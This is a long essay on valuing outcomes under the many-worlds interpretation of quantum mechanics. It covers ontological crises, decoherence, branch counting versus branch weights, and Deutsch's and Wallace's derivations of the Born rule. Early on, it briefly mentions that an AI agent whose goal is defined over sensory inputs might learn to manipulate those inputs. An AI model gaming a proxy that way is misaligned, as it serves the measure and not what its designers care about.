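# How to value outcomes if quantum mechanics means that the world branches

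## What changes for values when the world is taken to branch

The Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, or many-worlds interpretation, is the view that the quantum state describes all of reality and never collapses, so that every possible outcome of a quantum process occurs. The American physicist Hugh Everett proposed it in 1957. On this view, if a radioactive atom may or may not decay within an hour, then afterward there are parts of reality where it has decayed and parts where it has not, and people live in both. Most of the debate is about whether the view is true, but anyone who believes it, or takes it seriously, also has to consider how to value outcomes. Much of what people value, and nearly every rule they have for choosing under risk, depends on the assumption that only one of the possible futures will happen. If they all happen, people need to restate those values and rules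 before they can apply them.

### Ontological crises

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this predicament an ontological crisis. The paper considers an artificial agent whose goal is a utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for better. Those states are defined in the agent's ontology, its model of what the world contains. If the agent replaces that model with a more accurate one, the old function may no longer apply to anything in it. De Blanc noted that the agent then cannot plan towards its goal until it resolves the crisis.

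De Blanc's own example involves quantum physics. A designer builds an agent that knows only classical physics and gives it the goal of holding a region of space at a set temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal is ultimately about atoms. The designer then swaps in a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent now has a better model of the room but no way to tell which states of the room are good. The designer could instead define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which remain defined whatever model it uses. De Blanc found this unsatisfying because the designer cares about the room, and the inputs are only a proxy that the agent might learn to manipulate. He preferred to translate the original goal into the new model, and sketched a method for doing so.

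De Blanc added that human beings go through such crises too. These are harder to notice, because nobody has a written utility function and people can usually keep their everyday picture of persons, objects and a single future while using physics only for predictions. That works until something they care about depends on the difference between the everyday picture and the physical one. Whether the Everett interpretation causes such a crisis depends on what exactly it replaces the single future with.

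### The physics in one example

Take a particle with a property called spin, which gives one of two results, "up" or "down", when a device measures it along a chosen direction. A physicist can prepare the particle in the state

√0.9 |up⟩ + √0.1 |down⟩

A sum of this kind is a superposition. The numbers in front, √0.9 (about 0.95) and √0.1 (about 0.32), are amplitudes, which can be negative or complex. The squared size of an amplitude is its weight, here 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down", and the weights sum to one. The Born rule, a standard part of quantum mechanics, equates the probability of an outcome with its weight. A physicist who measures 1,000 particles prepared in this way should expect about 900 to give "up".

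Because of interference, amplitudes cannot simply express ignorance about whether a particle is already up or down. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, illustrates this with atoms that travel towards a screen through a barrier with two slits. To find the probability that an atom lands at a given spot, one adds the amplitudes for the two routes and then squares the sum. Suppose the amplitude is 0.3 through the left slit and −0.3 through the right. Either route alone would give a probability of 0.09. If every atom took one route or the other, and the amplitudes only expressed our ignorance of which, the total probability would be 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Instead, the amplitudes add up to 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and no atom lands there.

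Next comes the measurement. Left to itself, a quantum state changes according to the Schrödinger equation, and that equation is linear: if it turns A into A′ and B into B′, it turns a sum of A and B into the same sum of A′ and B′. A working device that meets an "up" particle ends up reading "up", and one that meets a "down" particle ends up reading "down". Linearity then settles what happens when the device meets the superposition:

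(√0.9 |up⟩ + √0.1 |down⟩) |device ready⟩ → √0.9 |up, device reads "up"⟩ + √0.1 |down, device reads "down"⟩

A person who looks at the device is one more physical system, so the same reasoning applies to her. The state comes to contain a term in which she sees "up" and a term in which she sees "down", but none in which she sees a blur. Many textbooks then add a rule, the collapse of the quantum state, which keeps one term at random with the Born probabilities and deletes the other. Everett left this rule out, so both terms remain.

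Two terms in a sum can still interfere, so they are not yet two worlds. Decoherence is the process by which parts of the quantum state stop interfering as their surroundings record the difference between them. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (McKeever and Nazir, 2026) gives the size of the interference term as the product of the two amplitudes and the overlap between the corresponding states of the environment. The overlap is 1 if the environment is the same in both cases and 0 if the two states are perfectly distinguishable. In the example, the amplitudes multiply to √0.9 × √0.1 = 0.3. Suppose each air molecule that bounces off the device's pointer reduces the overlap by a factor of 0.99. After a thousand molecules, the overlap is about 0.00004 and the interference term has dropped from 0.3 to about 0.00001. In an ordinary room, far more than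 a thousand molecules hit the pointer in a moment.

From then on, each part of the state develops as if the other were absent, and from the inside each looks like an ordinary world. Each part is a branch, and its branch weight is the squared size of its amplitude, which is 0.9 for the "up" branch and 0.1 for the "down" branch. McKeever and Nazir caution that decoherence never suppresses interference completely, so there is no exact moment at which one branch becomes two. They also caution that the full state still contains every alternative after decoherence. Other interpretations need to explain why a single result occurs, whereas on the Everett interpretation there is no single result.

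Branching does not require a laboratory. Wallace describes a cosmic ray that both does and does not strike a strand of DNA, after which a cell both does and does not mutate. Small differences like this grow into large ones all the time. If the view is right, branching affects many everyday risks as well as the rare choices that someone deliberately ties to a quantum device.

### How contested the interpretation is

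*What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney, 2025) reports on a survey for which the journal *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers and received 1,101 responses. The most popular choice, with 36%, was the Copenhagen interpretation, a practical and widely taught approach that treats measurement as a special step and leaves it unexplained. Approaches on which the quantum state represents only information had 17%, and many worlds had 15%. Another 7% chose pilot-wave theory, in which particles always have definite positions and a wave steers them, and 4% chose theories in which collapse is a physical process that happens by itself. The questionnaire listed many worlds and "consistent histories", an approach without branching worlds, as a single option, and *Nature* later published a correction. This probably had little effect on the 15% figure, because only three people wrote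 in to say that they preferred consistent histories, and none of them had chosen the shared option.

Only 24% of respondents thought that their favoured interpretation was correct, and the rest considered it adequate or merely useful. An older and much smaller poll had similar results. MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists' Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) reports that six of 33 participants (18%) at a 2011 conference in Austria chose many worlds, while 42% chose Copenhagen. Neither poll drew a random sample, but they support the modest claim that the Everett interpretation is an established minority view.

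Wallace, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, argues that quantum mechanics, in the form physicists now use, already is the Everett interpretation, so he thinks it is a mistake to treat Everett as one option among several. When physicists model a measuring device in detail, they treat it as one more quantum system under the Schrödinger equation. They treat classical behaviour as an approximation that emerges through decoherence, and they use collapse, if at all, as an optional shortcut in calculation. Wallace concludes that the quantum state in this theory describes what is there. Interference rules out reading the state as a summary of ignorance about ordinary properties. Nor can it be just a tool for predicting measurement results, since "measurement" is no longer a basic notion of the theory and the predictions would have no independent subject matter. The usual objection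 is that nobody ever sees a cat that is neither alive nor dead. Wallace gives Everett's reply that the theory does not predict that anyone would, for the same reason that applied to the observer of the spin device.

One could instead avoid branching by changing the theory, as pilot-wave and collapse theories do. These reproduce the quantum predictions for slow particles when there is no electromagnetic radiation. But Wallace argues that no known version covers more than a small part of what quantum mechanics successfully predicts, because most of those predictions depend on quantum field theory.

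He concedes that there are several ways to avoid his conclusion. One could give up the idea that physics describes the world from no particular point of view, as in some readings of Carlo Rovelli's relational approach. His account of what physicists do might be wrong, and he asks non-specialist readers to take much of it on trust. Experiments might also show that superpositions of large objects collapse, perhaps because of gravity.

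His argument also leaves unexplained how experiments can support quantum mechanics if the world branches. The evidence for the theory consists largely of frequencies, such as 900 results of "up" in 1,000 trials, which support it because it makes them probable. If every sequence of results occurs in some branch, a defender must explain in what sense the observed one was probable, and McKeever and Nazir list this among the interpretation's unsettled problems. Whether branch weights can be treated as probabilities therefore affects how credible the view is, as well as its consequences for ethics.

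People can work out how to restate their values for a branching world without first deciding whether the world branches. Wallace recommends working out how philosophical assumptions would have to change if people accepted the quantum multiverse "if only for the sake of argument". Someone who thinks the Everett interpretation is 15% likely still has reason to ask what she should want if it is true. Even a person who gives it no credence can study it as an ontological crisis in which the new model is unusually precise, which makes it possible to see exactly which parts of the old values have lost their basis.

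### Valuing choices when there is one future

The standard recipe for choice under risk has three steps. List the histories that might follow from each available act. Give each history a utility. Multiply each utility by the chance of that history given the act, and add up the results:

expected utility of an act = sum over histories of (chance of the history given the act) × (utility of the history)

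The recommended act is the one with the highest total.

Suppose a patient with a chronic illness can accept a treatment whose effect depends on the spin measurement described above. If the device reads "up", the treatment cures her; if it reads "down", the treatment kills her. She assigns a utility of 100 to being cured, 80 to living with the illness, and 0 to death. Accepting the treatment has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, and declining has an expected utility of 80. According to the recipe, she should accept. If she rated life with the illness at 95 instead, she should decline.

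On the usual account, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, a utility such as 80 represents a preference between gambles. Rating life with the illness at 80 means being indifferent between that life and a lottery with an 80% chance of a cure and a 20% chance of death. The calculation therefore uses chance twice, first to set the utilities and then to weight them in the sum.

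The same method works for people who decide on behalf of others. A health minister who offers the treatment to 1,000 such patients, each with a separate measurement, can give every possible history a utility that reflects the welfare of everyone in it. She should expect about 100 deaths. In one possible history all 1,000 patients die, and the chance of this is 0.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. If the world has only one future, she can be practically certain that this will not happen.

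### What loses its referent

Branching leaves much of this unchanged. Wallace holds that even a body's location is an approximate notion that emerges from something stranger, but emergent things still exist. A branch contains patients, pain and rooms with temperatures. The crisis is milder here than for the agent with the temperature goal, because the patient's wish not to suffer still refers to something definite within each branch. Branching causes trouble for the phrases that connect a present choice to what comes after it.

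If the world branches, an act no longer has a single outcome. If the patient accepts the treatment, she is really cured in a branch of weight 0.9 and really dead in a branch of weight 0.1. The minister's disaster, which she could safely dismiss, also happens in some branch. Each branch still has its own outcome, but the act brings about all the branches together, and the patient's utilities don't include a value for a cure and a death together. She has to decide how the value of the whole depends on the values of the branches. Her utilities are 100 for a cure and 0 for death. If she multiplies each by its branch weight and adds the results, which is the weighted-mean rule, she gets 90 again and accepts. If she gives the two results equal importance, she gets 50 and declines. This choice didn't arise when she was multiplying utilities by chances, because nobody proposes to treat a 10% chance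 and a 90% chance alike.

If the world branches, it is no longer obvious what "the chance of it" is a chance of. A patient who knows the quantum state and the laws knows in advance everything that will happen to it. De Blanc distinguished an agent's uncertainty about which model is correct from its uncertainty about which state the world is in according to the model. Under the Everett interpretation, the patient appears to have no uncertainty of the second kind about the measurement. The figure 0.1 remains in the physics, and weights still follow the arithmetic of probability. For example, two measurements in a row give branches with weights 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01, which again sum to one.

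Wallace identifies objective probability with branch weight and argues that people in a branching world constantly face self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which branch one is in while knowing everything about the world as a whole. A doctor who has not yet looked at the device has this uncertainty. The patient, however, has to decide before there are two branches to be in, and she needs to know why branch weight should guide her choice at all. Weight may be probability in some sense that still applies when the world branches, or it may instead be a caring measure, which represents how much she cares about what happens in each future branch. The answer also affects her utilities, because the 80 for life with the illness was itself defined in terms of chances.

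Prudence depends on the meaning of a third phrase, "my future". Once the device has fired, there is a doctor who sees a cure and a doctor who sees a death, and both remember the same morning. Philosophers such as Derek Parfit and David Lewis discussed people who divide like this as imaginary cases, and Wallace observes that on the Everett interpretation the real world is full of them. The worlds can be described as overlapping, meaning that they share a single past and then split, so the doctor before the measurement is one person with two continuations. They can also be described as diverging, meaning that they were always distinct but matched until the measurement, so there were two doctors from the start and neither could tell which one he was. Wallace suspects that there may be no fact about which description is right. Someone who saves for retirement or fears an operation still has to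 decide which later people's fortunes count as her own, and whether a death in one branch is her death if she lives on in another.

Finally, many people care about how many lives there are and how well they go, but branching makes it unclear how to count them. Before the measurement the hospital had one doctor. If the doctors in both branches now count as full persons, the measurement has doubled their number. On the total view, which values a population by the sum of its members' welfare, every event that causes branching would then create good and bad lives on a far larger scale than anything people do on purpose. On the average view, which values a population by its mean welfare, a doubling in which everyone fared the same would make no difference. If each person instead counts in proportion to the weight of their branch, 0.9 or 0.1, the total stays at one doctor and the measurement has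 created nobody. It may not even be possible to count people across branches, since Wallace argues that branches have no definite number. So anyone who cares about the size of the population must decide whether branching multiplies value or only spreads the same amount over more branches.

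## Choosing a rule for weighing branches

To decide whether to accept the treatment when both results will happen, the patient needs a rule for combining the values of the branches into a single value for the act, as well as her utilities. A small example shows that her earlier values do not determine this rule.

### Four rules that agree on a single branch

Consider four candidates:

- The weighted-mean rule: multiply the utility of each branch by its weight and add up the results.
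- Branch counting: add up the utilities of the branches and divide by the number of branches.
- The worst-branch rule: value an act at the utility of its worst branch.
- The best-branch rule: value an act at the utility of its best branch, so that all that matters is whether some branch goes well.

If an act leads to a single branch of weight 1 and utility 10, all four rules on the list give it a value of 10. The same holds for any other utility, so a person can adopt any of the rules without changing how she ranks single histories.

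Suppose an act leads to +10 on a branch of weight 0.9 and −50 on a branch of weight 0.1, and the alternative leads to 0 on every branch.

| Rule | Value of the act | Choice against a sure 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = +4 | Accept |
| Branch counting | (10 − 50) / 2 = −20 | Decline |
| Worst branch | −50 | Decline |
| Best branch | +10 | Accept |

Two people could agree on the utility of every history, make the same choices all their lives, and still disagree about this act. Neither would contradict an earlier preference, because all their earlier preferences were about acts they expected to have one outcome.

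A person who used to multiply utilities by chances needs a reason to treat branch weights the same way, even though the weighted mean uses the same numbers. When she accepts a 10% chance of −50, she accepts that it may happen to her. She might still refuse to make it certain that somebody suffers −50 so that others can have +10. Her old choices are compatible with either accepting or refusing that trade.

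These four rules are also not the only options. Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he keeps online with a warning that he may no longer endorse it, reports an example from the philosopher Adam Elga. Someone would rather be a physicist than a musician, but would most like to be a physicist in some branches and a musician in others. None of the four rules can rank this mixture above being a physicist in every branch. Wallace does not share the preference. He compares it to tossing a coin to decide which of two friends gets the last piece of chocolate. In that case, one values the fair procedure, and can include it in the description of each outcome. He admits that this reply does not cover every example, though he finds the remaining ones contrived.

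The philosopher David Albert invented a stranger rule, which multiplies each branch's weight by the body mass of the agent in that branch (discussed in Mallah 2008, *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation*). If the agent is twice as heavy in the bad branch of the example as in the good one, the two branches count in the ratio 9 to 2, the act has a value of about −0.9, and she should decline. Albert uses the rule, which he does not recommend, to show how many rules are available if any physical quantity can set a branch's importance.

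### Judging by the worst or the best branch

The worst-branch and best-branch rules ignore weights. If the weight of the −50 branch fell from 0.1 to one in a billion, the worst-branch rule would still give −50. If the weights were then swapped, so that the −50 branch had almost all the weight and the +10 branch had very little, the best-branch rule would still give +10.

Both rules also do little to distinguish between acts. Saunders (2021), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, points out that a quantum state confined to one region at the start is non-zero everywhere an instant later. So if every part of the state with a non-zero amplitude counts as a branch, almost anything that could follow from an act does follow on some branch. The "sure 0" in the example is not sure, because the person who declines the bet meets disaster on some branches of tiny weight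 and has extraordinary luck on others. If the health minister refuses the treatment for her 1,000 patients, there is also a branch on which they all die from other causes. The worst branches of all acts are then about equally bad and the best about equally good, so neither rule gives her much reason to choose one act over another.

She could avoid this by ignoring branches below some very small weight. But then she is treating low weight as a reason to care less about a branch, and she would have to explain why weight makes no difference above the cut-off.

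### Why people want to count

Branch counting is a more serious rival to the weighted mean, because it reflects the idea that everyone who exists matters equally. Khawaja defends it at length in *Conquering Mount Everett*. People on a low-weight branch have the same kind of brain as people on a high-weight branch, and their pain is just as intense. He argues that if I want to avoid pain because of what it is like, I have no reason to mind it less where the weight is small. The physicist Lev Vaidman has proposed that weight measures the degree to which a branch exists, but Khawaja notes that Vaidman accepts that mass, spin and all other physical properties are independent of weight.

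Wallace took this worry seriously in 2005. He imagined a detector that displays the weight of one's branch on a dial, and asked why anyone should care about the reading. He answered that quantum mechanics makes such a detector impossible. One can always divide a branch further, so only events, such as the device reading "up", have weights, and a person has no weight of her own. This rules out comparing a low-weight person with a high-weight person, but it does not by itself explain why anyone should care in proportion to weight.

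Counting branches also has a natural basis in the theory of belief. In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Sebens and Carroll (2015) discuss Elga's principle that an observer should be equally confident in each place she might be, as far as she can tell. Someone who has not yet looked at the device might be on either branch, so the principle seems to give "up" and "down" a probability of one half each, but Sebens and Carroll reject this application.

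Counting branches conflicts with experiment if it is used as a guide to belief. Saunders makes the general point in *The Everett Interpretation* (2021), and the spin measurement with weights 0.9 and 0.1 illustrates it. Ten such measurements in a row, with one branch for each sequence of results, produce 1,024 branches. "Up" appears four, five or six times in 672 of them, which together have only 1.3% of the weight. The 11 branches with nine or ten "up" results have 74% of the weight. Physicists who do experiments of this kind see frequencies close to nine in ten. If people in a branching world ought to expect what most branches contain, the Everett interpretation makes the wrong predictions. Khawaja accepts this and presents his defence of counting as an argument against the interpretation.

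Someone could use branch weights to set her beliefs and still count branches to decide how much to care about each outcome. She would expect to see "up" nine times in ten, yet give the bad result in the example half of her concern. This is consistent, and evidence about frequencies could not refute it. But she would still need there to be a definite number of branches to count.

### Whether there is a number to count

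Wallace argues that there is no number of branches, even an approximate one. To count branches, one first has to divide the quantum state into them, and decoherence does not fix how fine the division should be. One can describe a laboratory by the position of the pointer alone, or also include the position of a speck of dust, to the nearest millimetre or tenth of a millimetre. Each finer description turns one branch into several. Eventually the parts are so small that they interfere again and are no longer branches, but this happens gradually, so no description is the finest one. Wallace says that the number of branches fluctuates wildly as we refine the description. In a passage Khawaja quotes from *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), Wallace concludes that the question of how many branches there are "does not, ultimately, make sense".

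Someone who counts branches needs only the proportion of each kind, not the total, but that proportion can depend on how finely the branches are described. Suppose the device has more moving parts when it registers "up" than when it registers "down". A coarse description has one branch of each kind, and the act has a value of −20. A finer description might have three "up" branches for each "down" branch, which gives (30 − 50) / 4 = −5. A still finer one might have seven for each, which gives (70 − 50) / 8 = +2.5, so she should now accept, even though the act is the same.

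Saunders also objects that the proportions depend on the inner workings of the device. In a realistic model, many distinct device states register "up" and many others register "down", and the particle's amplitudes don't affect how many there are of each as long as neither amplitude is zero. If the weight of "down" shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001 and then to one in a trillion, the two-branch count gives −20 each time, and it jumps to +10 only when the weight is exactly zero. No one can align a real device precisely enough to make the weight exactly zero, so in practice the count never changes with the particle's state. Saunders considers the sudden jump at zero the decisive objection to ordinary branch counting, since everything else in quantum mechanics, including decoherence, varies smoothly with the state.

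One of Wallace's reasons is that realistic models have infinitely many dimensions. Mallah replies that one can count in a finite model and let its size grow. Another reason is that branching happens everywhere in nature, which Mallah considers irrelevant to whether the branches have a number. But he agrees that decoherence is continuous and imprecisely defined, and that this makes the branches it produces unsuitable for counting.

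Mallah mainly objects to Wallace treating the failure of branch counting as support for weighing branches by weight. He calls this a non sequitur. If probabilities depended on the number of branches and no such number existed, there would be no probabilities, and the Everett interpretation might be false. *Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) similarly argues that if branch numbers fluctuate as much as Wallace and his allies claim, the statistics of experiments could be unpredictable instead of following the Born rule. There may also be things to count other than branches. Mallah would count the computations that a physical system carries out, because he thinks they give rise to observers, though he concedes that nobody yet knows how to do this properly.

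I think Mallah is right that ruling out branch counting does not by itself justify the weighted mean. But his objection does not help anyone who wants to count branches, since he grants that decoherence produces no definite number of them.

### What happens when a branch splits again

Even if there is a definite number of branches, branch counting is unstable over time. Suppose a bet pays 10 on result 1 and loses 12 on result 2, and each result has one branch. By branch counting, the bet is worth (10 − 12) / 2 = −1, so one should refuse it. Later, an event that nobody cares about splits the result-1 branch in two. There are now two branches with a gain of 10 and one with a loss of 12, so the value becomes (10 + 10 − 12) / 3, or about +2.67, and the bet looks attractive even though the split had nothing to do with it.

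Weights do not have this problem. If each result has a weight of 0.5, the later event splits the weight of result 1 into two weights of 0.25. The value is still 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1.

If the count sets degrees of belief, it raises the probability of result 1 from one half to two thirds. *The Everett Interpretation*, which credits the argument to Wallace, shows that this breaks a basic rule of probability. The probability of result 1 at the later time should equal a sum over the earlier results, with the probability of each multiplied by the probability of result 1 given that earlier result. Earlier results do not change, so the sum is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2.

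Sebens and Carroll describe a version with two people. Alice measures a particle, and Bob measures another one only if Alice's device reads "up". Alice has not looked at either device. After Bob's measurement there are three branches, but the quantum description of Alice, her device and her particle is exactly the same as if Bob had never been involved. If Alice counts branches, Bob's measurement changes her expectations even though it affects nothing she is asking about.

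She might choose to count branches only after all the splitting is over, but Wallace points out that it never is. To evaluate a bet, she would have to work out how much branching it will lead to over the rest of the universe's history, including branching from microscopic events that no one will ever notice. He thinks a principle of rational choice cannot demand something so far beyond anyone's abilities. Mallah replies that what people can do in practice has no bearing on whether branching affects probabilities. He adds that if all we can do is give up on counting, we might just as well treat every possibility alike as use the weights.

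Another repair is to count branches separately at each split. Result 1 gets a probability of one half when it first occurs, and its two later branches get one quarter each. The bet keeps its value of −1, and the probabilities are consistent. *The Everett Interpretation* objects that this rule still disagrees with the Born rule and would allow faster-than-light signals. The bet's value under this rule also depends on whether a process counts as one split or two. Wallace compares a two-way split in which one branch later splits in two with a single three-way split that leads to the same three branches. Under the rule, the bet is worth −1 in the first case and +2.67 in the second. Because decoherence is gradual, there will often be no fact about which one happened.

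### Counting when one looks

Khawaja proposes a rule he calls Indexed Branch-Counting, under which people count the branches that exist when they observe the result. If the bettor looks at the device straight away, there are two branches and each result gets a probability of one half. If she keeps her eyes closed until after the later split, there are three, and result 1 gets two thirds. He accepts that her confidence should depend on when she opens her eyes. He argues that these probabilities describe her ignorance of which branch she is in, so they can depend on facts about her.

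Khawaja gives two arguments for his rule, which assumes that there are finitely many branches. One is based on accuracy. Before they see the result, all the bettor's successors have the same degree of confidence in result 1, and each is wrong by some amount. Khawaja squares these errors, adds them up over the branches, and finds the degree of confidence that minimizes the total. If two of three branches contain result 1, a confidence of 1/2 gives a total of 0.75, and a confidence of 2/3 gives the minimum, about 0.67. In general, the total is smallest when the confidence equals the fraction of branches that contain the result.

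The sum counts every successor's error equally. If we instead multiply each error by its branch's weight, here 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the total error is 0.25 for 1/2 and 0.28 for 2/3, so 1/2 is best. Khawaja acknowledges this and relies on the argument about equal pain to justify leaving the weights out. The accuracy argument can therefore persuade only people who were already inclined to care about successors equally.

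The other argument, without appealing to care, requires a person to be indifferent between any two ways of distributing observers over the branches if the same number of observers see each result. If she is one of three observers, each on a different branch, there are six possible arrangements. Two of the six put her on any given branch, so each branch gets one third. But branches can differ in weight, and a defender of weights will say that swapping observers between unequal branches can matter.

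Khawaja also answers the claim that branches have no definite number. He says that chances may be vague too, yet people still let them guide their beliefs. A person could hold an imprecise degree of confidence that covers every acceptable way of counting, or accept whatever holds on all of them. He argues that the proportions of branches do not follow the weights on any of them. This answers the charge that counting is meaningless, but it may leave her without guidance. In the earlier example, if the acceptable descriptions range from one to seven "up" branches per "down" branch, the value of the act lies anywhere between −20 and +2.5, so she cannot tell whether it is better than 0.

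Counting branches at the moment of observation also suits beliefs better than values. A belief about a result is settled once the person sees the result. For other goods, Khawaja suggests counting branches once the person has used up the payoff. That might work for a bar of chocolate, but the patient's cure is valuable because of the decades that follow, and her branch keeps splitting throughout them.

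### Counting parts of equal weight

Saunders agrees that ordinary counting fails, but he does not want to give up numbers, since it seems odd to say that there are many worlds and then deny that "how many" means anything. He models his approach on how the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann counted the possible states of a gas in 1877. There are infinitely many such states, so Boltzmann divided the space of possible states into small cells of equal volume and counted the cells. The number of cells in a region depends on the chosen cell volume, but the ratio between the numbers for two regions does not, apart from rounding.

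Saunders does the same with the quantum state. He picks a small unit of amplitude and divides the state into histories that all have an amplitude of that size, and therefore equal weight. In the example, dividing the state into parts of weight 0.01 gives 90 parts with +10 and 10 parts with −50, so the average is (900 − 500) / 100 = +4. Parts of weight 0.001 give 900 and 100, which also average +4. This count agrees with the weighted mean and recovers the Born rule. The numbers also change smoothly with the state, up to a rounding error that shrinks for longer histories. A later split doesn't change the average, because it only sorts the parts that already belong to result 1 into smaller groups.

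The method assumes that decoherence allows a division into very small parts of equal weight. Saunders thinks it does, because branching in ordinary surroundings is fast and pervasive. Khawaja objects that these equal parts are not the branches decoherence provides. He argues that, for any fixed threshold for interference, the number of branches does not correspond to the weights, so insisting on equal weights either adds something to the theory or changes what "branch" means. He is also not persuaded by the argument from smoothness. The Schrödinger equation works the same way whatever rule people use to form expectations, so he sees no reason why the rule must be smooth.

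McKenzie openly takes a stronger view in *Many Discrete Worlds*. He proposes that there is a fixed, finite number of separate universes that never split, and that the number of identical copies of each kind of universe is proportional to its weight. If this were true, counting universes would give the Born rule. But the Everett interpretation, as Wallace and Saunders understand it, does not contain a definite number of copies.

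Saunders would reply to Khawaja that there may be true ratios even if there is no true number of branches, as with Boltzmann's cells. I think this reasonably defends the method as physics. As a guide to choice, the method helps someone torn between counting branches and weighing them, because she no longer has to pick one. But it does not show that parts of equal weight deserve equal importance, and Saunders acknowledges that his rule treats them as equally probable from the start. He justifies this with a symmetry argument by the physicist David Deutsch, which is also central to the attempts to derive the weighted-mean rule from axioms of rational choice.

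## Deriving the weighted-mean rule from axioms of rational choice

Deutsch (1999), in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions*, tried to derive the weighted-mean rule from a few conditions on rational preference, none of which mentions probability. He argued that a person who meets these conditions, knows the quantum state, and accepts all of quantum mechanics except the Born rule must act as if the probability of each outcome were its weight. If he is right, the weighted-mean rule needs no separate defence, because anyone who rejects it violates a condition she has other reasons to accept.

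Ordinary decision theory has a similar but weaker theorem. Wallace (2018) explains in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* that a person whose preferences among bets meet certain conditions must act as if she assigned probabilities to the outcomes and maximized expected utility. But the theorem doesn't determine which probabilities, so someone can be 99% confident that an apparently fair coin will land heads without violating any of the conditions. Most decision theorists therefore add a postulate that people should match their confidence to the objective chances when they know them. Deutsch claimed to derive the corresponding link for branch weights.

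### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch considers games in which a physicist measures a particle and the player receives a payoff that depends on the result. The value of a game is the sure payoff that the player would accept in its place. He assumes that her preferences are transitive (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C) and makes three further assumptions about values:

- Additivity: receiving two payoffs one after the other is worth the same as receiving their sum at once.
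- Substitutability: replacing part of a game with something of equal value leaves the value of the whole game unchanged.
- The zero-sum rule: if one player receives exactly what the other pays, the values of the game to the two players add up to zero.

Suppose a game with value V pays 10 if a particle is measured "up" and 2 if it is measured "down", and the two results have equal weight. If the player must also hand over 12 whatever happens, the game pays −2 on "up" and −10 on "down", and by additivity it is worth V − 12. The banker in the original game receives −10 on "up" and −2 on "down", and by the zero-sum rule the banker's side is worth −V. The player's modified game and the banker's side of the original offer the same payoffs on branches of equal weight, and differ only in which payoff goes with which result. Deutsch treats them as equally valuable, so V − 12 = −V and V = 6, the mean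 of 10 and 2. If the weights were 0.9 and 0.1, the argument would fail because one game would pay −2 on the larger-weight branch and the other would pay −10 there.

Substitutability extends the result to more branches. Replacing each payoff in a two-branch game with another two-branch game gives four equal branches, whose value is again the mean. If a game with three equal branches that pay a, b and c is worth W, then adding a fourth equal branch that pays W makes a game worth (a + b + c + W)/4. But this four-branch game is also a mixture of a three-branch game worth W and a sure payoff of W, so it is worth W. Therefore W = (a + b + c)/3.

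Treating the two games as equally valuable depends on a tacit premise that Wallace calls measurement neutrality. Under this premise, the player cares which state the physicist prepares, which quantity the device measures and what each result pays, but not how the device works. Within months, Barnum, Caves and colleagues (1999) objected in *Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* that Deutsch's derivation fails because it includes hidden probabilistic assumptions.

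Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, replied that the flaw they identified disappears if one assumes the Everett interpretation from the start, as Deutsch had done without making it clear. In a branching world, a measurement is an ordinary physical process, and one process can fit the descriptions of several games. For example, someone can relabel the readings on a dial and rewrite the list of payoffs to match. The description is now of a different game, but nothing physical has changed, so a person who cares about what happens has no reason to value it differently. Mallah objects that this deals only with different descriptions of a single process. Different processes can also carry out the same game, for example if one device records more details and so creates more branches. Wallace's later proof avoids this objection by deriving measurement neutrality from more basic axioms.

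### Wallace's axioms

In the later proof, which Wallace first circulated in 2009, an act is a single physical process that includes preparing a particle, measuring it and making the payment. Each act turns the current quantum state into a new one. A reward is everything about a branch that the person cares about, so she is indifferent between two branches with the same reward. Her successors are the people on later branches who continue her life.

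Four axioms describe which acts are available, and six constrain her preferences among them.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| **Available acts** | |
| Reward availability | She can always choose an act that gives a particular reward to all her successors. |
| Branching availability | For any list of positive weights that sum to one, she can choose an act that produces branches with those weights. |
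| Erasure | If two branches carry the same reward, there are acts that bring both to exactly the same physical state. |
| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so are all acts that differ from it by a small enough amount. |
| **Preferences** | |
| Ordering | She can rank all available acts, and the ranking has no cycles. |
| Diachronic consistency | If all her successors like one plan at least as much as another, so does she now. If one of them also strictly prefers it, so does she. |
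| Microstate indifference | She does not care about the exact microscopic state behind a given macroscopic situation. |
| Branching indifference | She does not mind extra branching that leaves all rewards as they were. |
| State supervenience | Her preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce. |
| Solution continuity | If she prefers one act to another, she still does after small enough changes to both. |

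Erasure may seem the least realistic of the ten. Wallace imagines someone who collects her reward and then throws the particle away without keeping a record of the result. In a real laboratory, the record would probably spread into the air and the walls instead of vanishing. Wallace argued in 2005 that this makes no difference, because the person doesn't mind how the record disperses. She can therefore value an actual dispersal just as she would value one that left the two branches in the same state.

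### The proof step by step

Begin with equal weights. Act A pays a reward if the particle is "up", and act B pays the same reward if it is "down":

A: √½ |up⟩ |reward⟩ + √½ |down⟩ |no reward⟩

B: √½ |down⟩ |reward⟩ + √½ |up⟩ |no reward⟩

Next, the successors erase every trace of whether the particle was up or down. Both acts then end in the same state:

√½ |blank⟩ |reward⟩ + √½ |blank′⟩ |no reward⟩

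By state supervenience, the person must be indifferent between A followed by erasure and B followed by erasure. Her successors are indifferent to the erasure because it leaves their rewards unchanged and, by branching indifference, any branching it causes doesn't matter to them. By diachronic consistency, she is therefore indifferent between A with and without erasure, and likewise for B. It follows by ordering that A and B are equally good.

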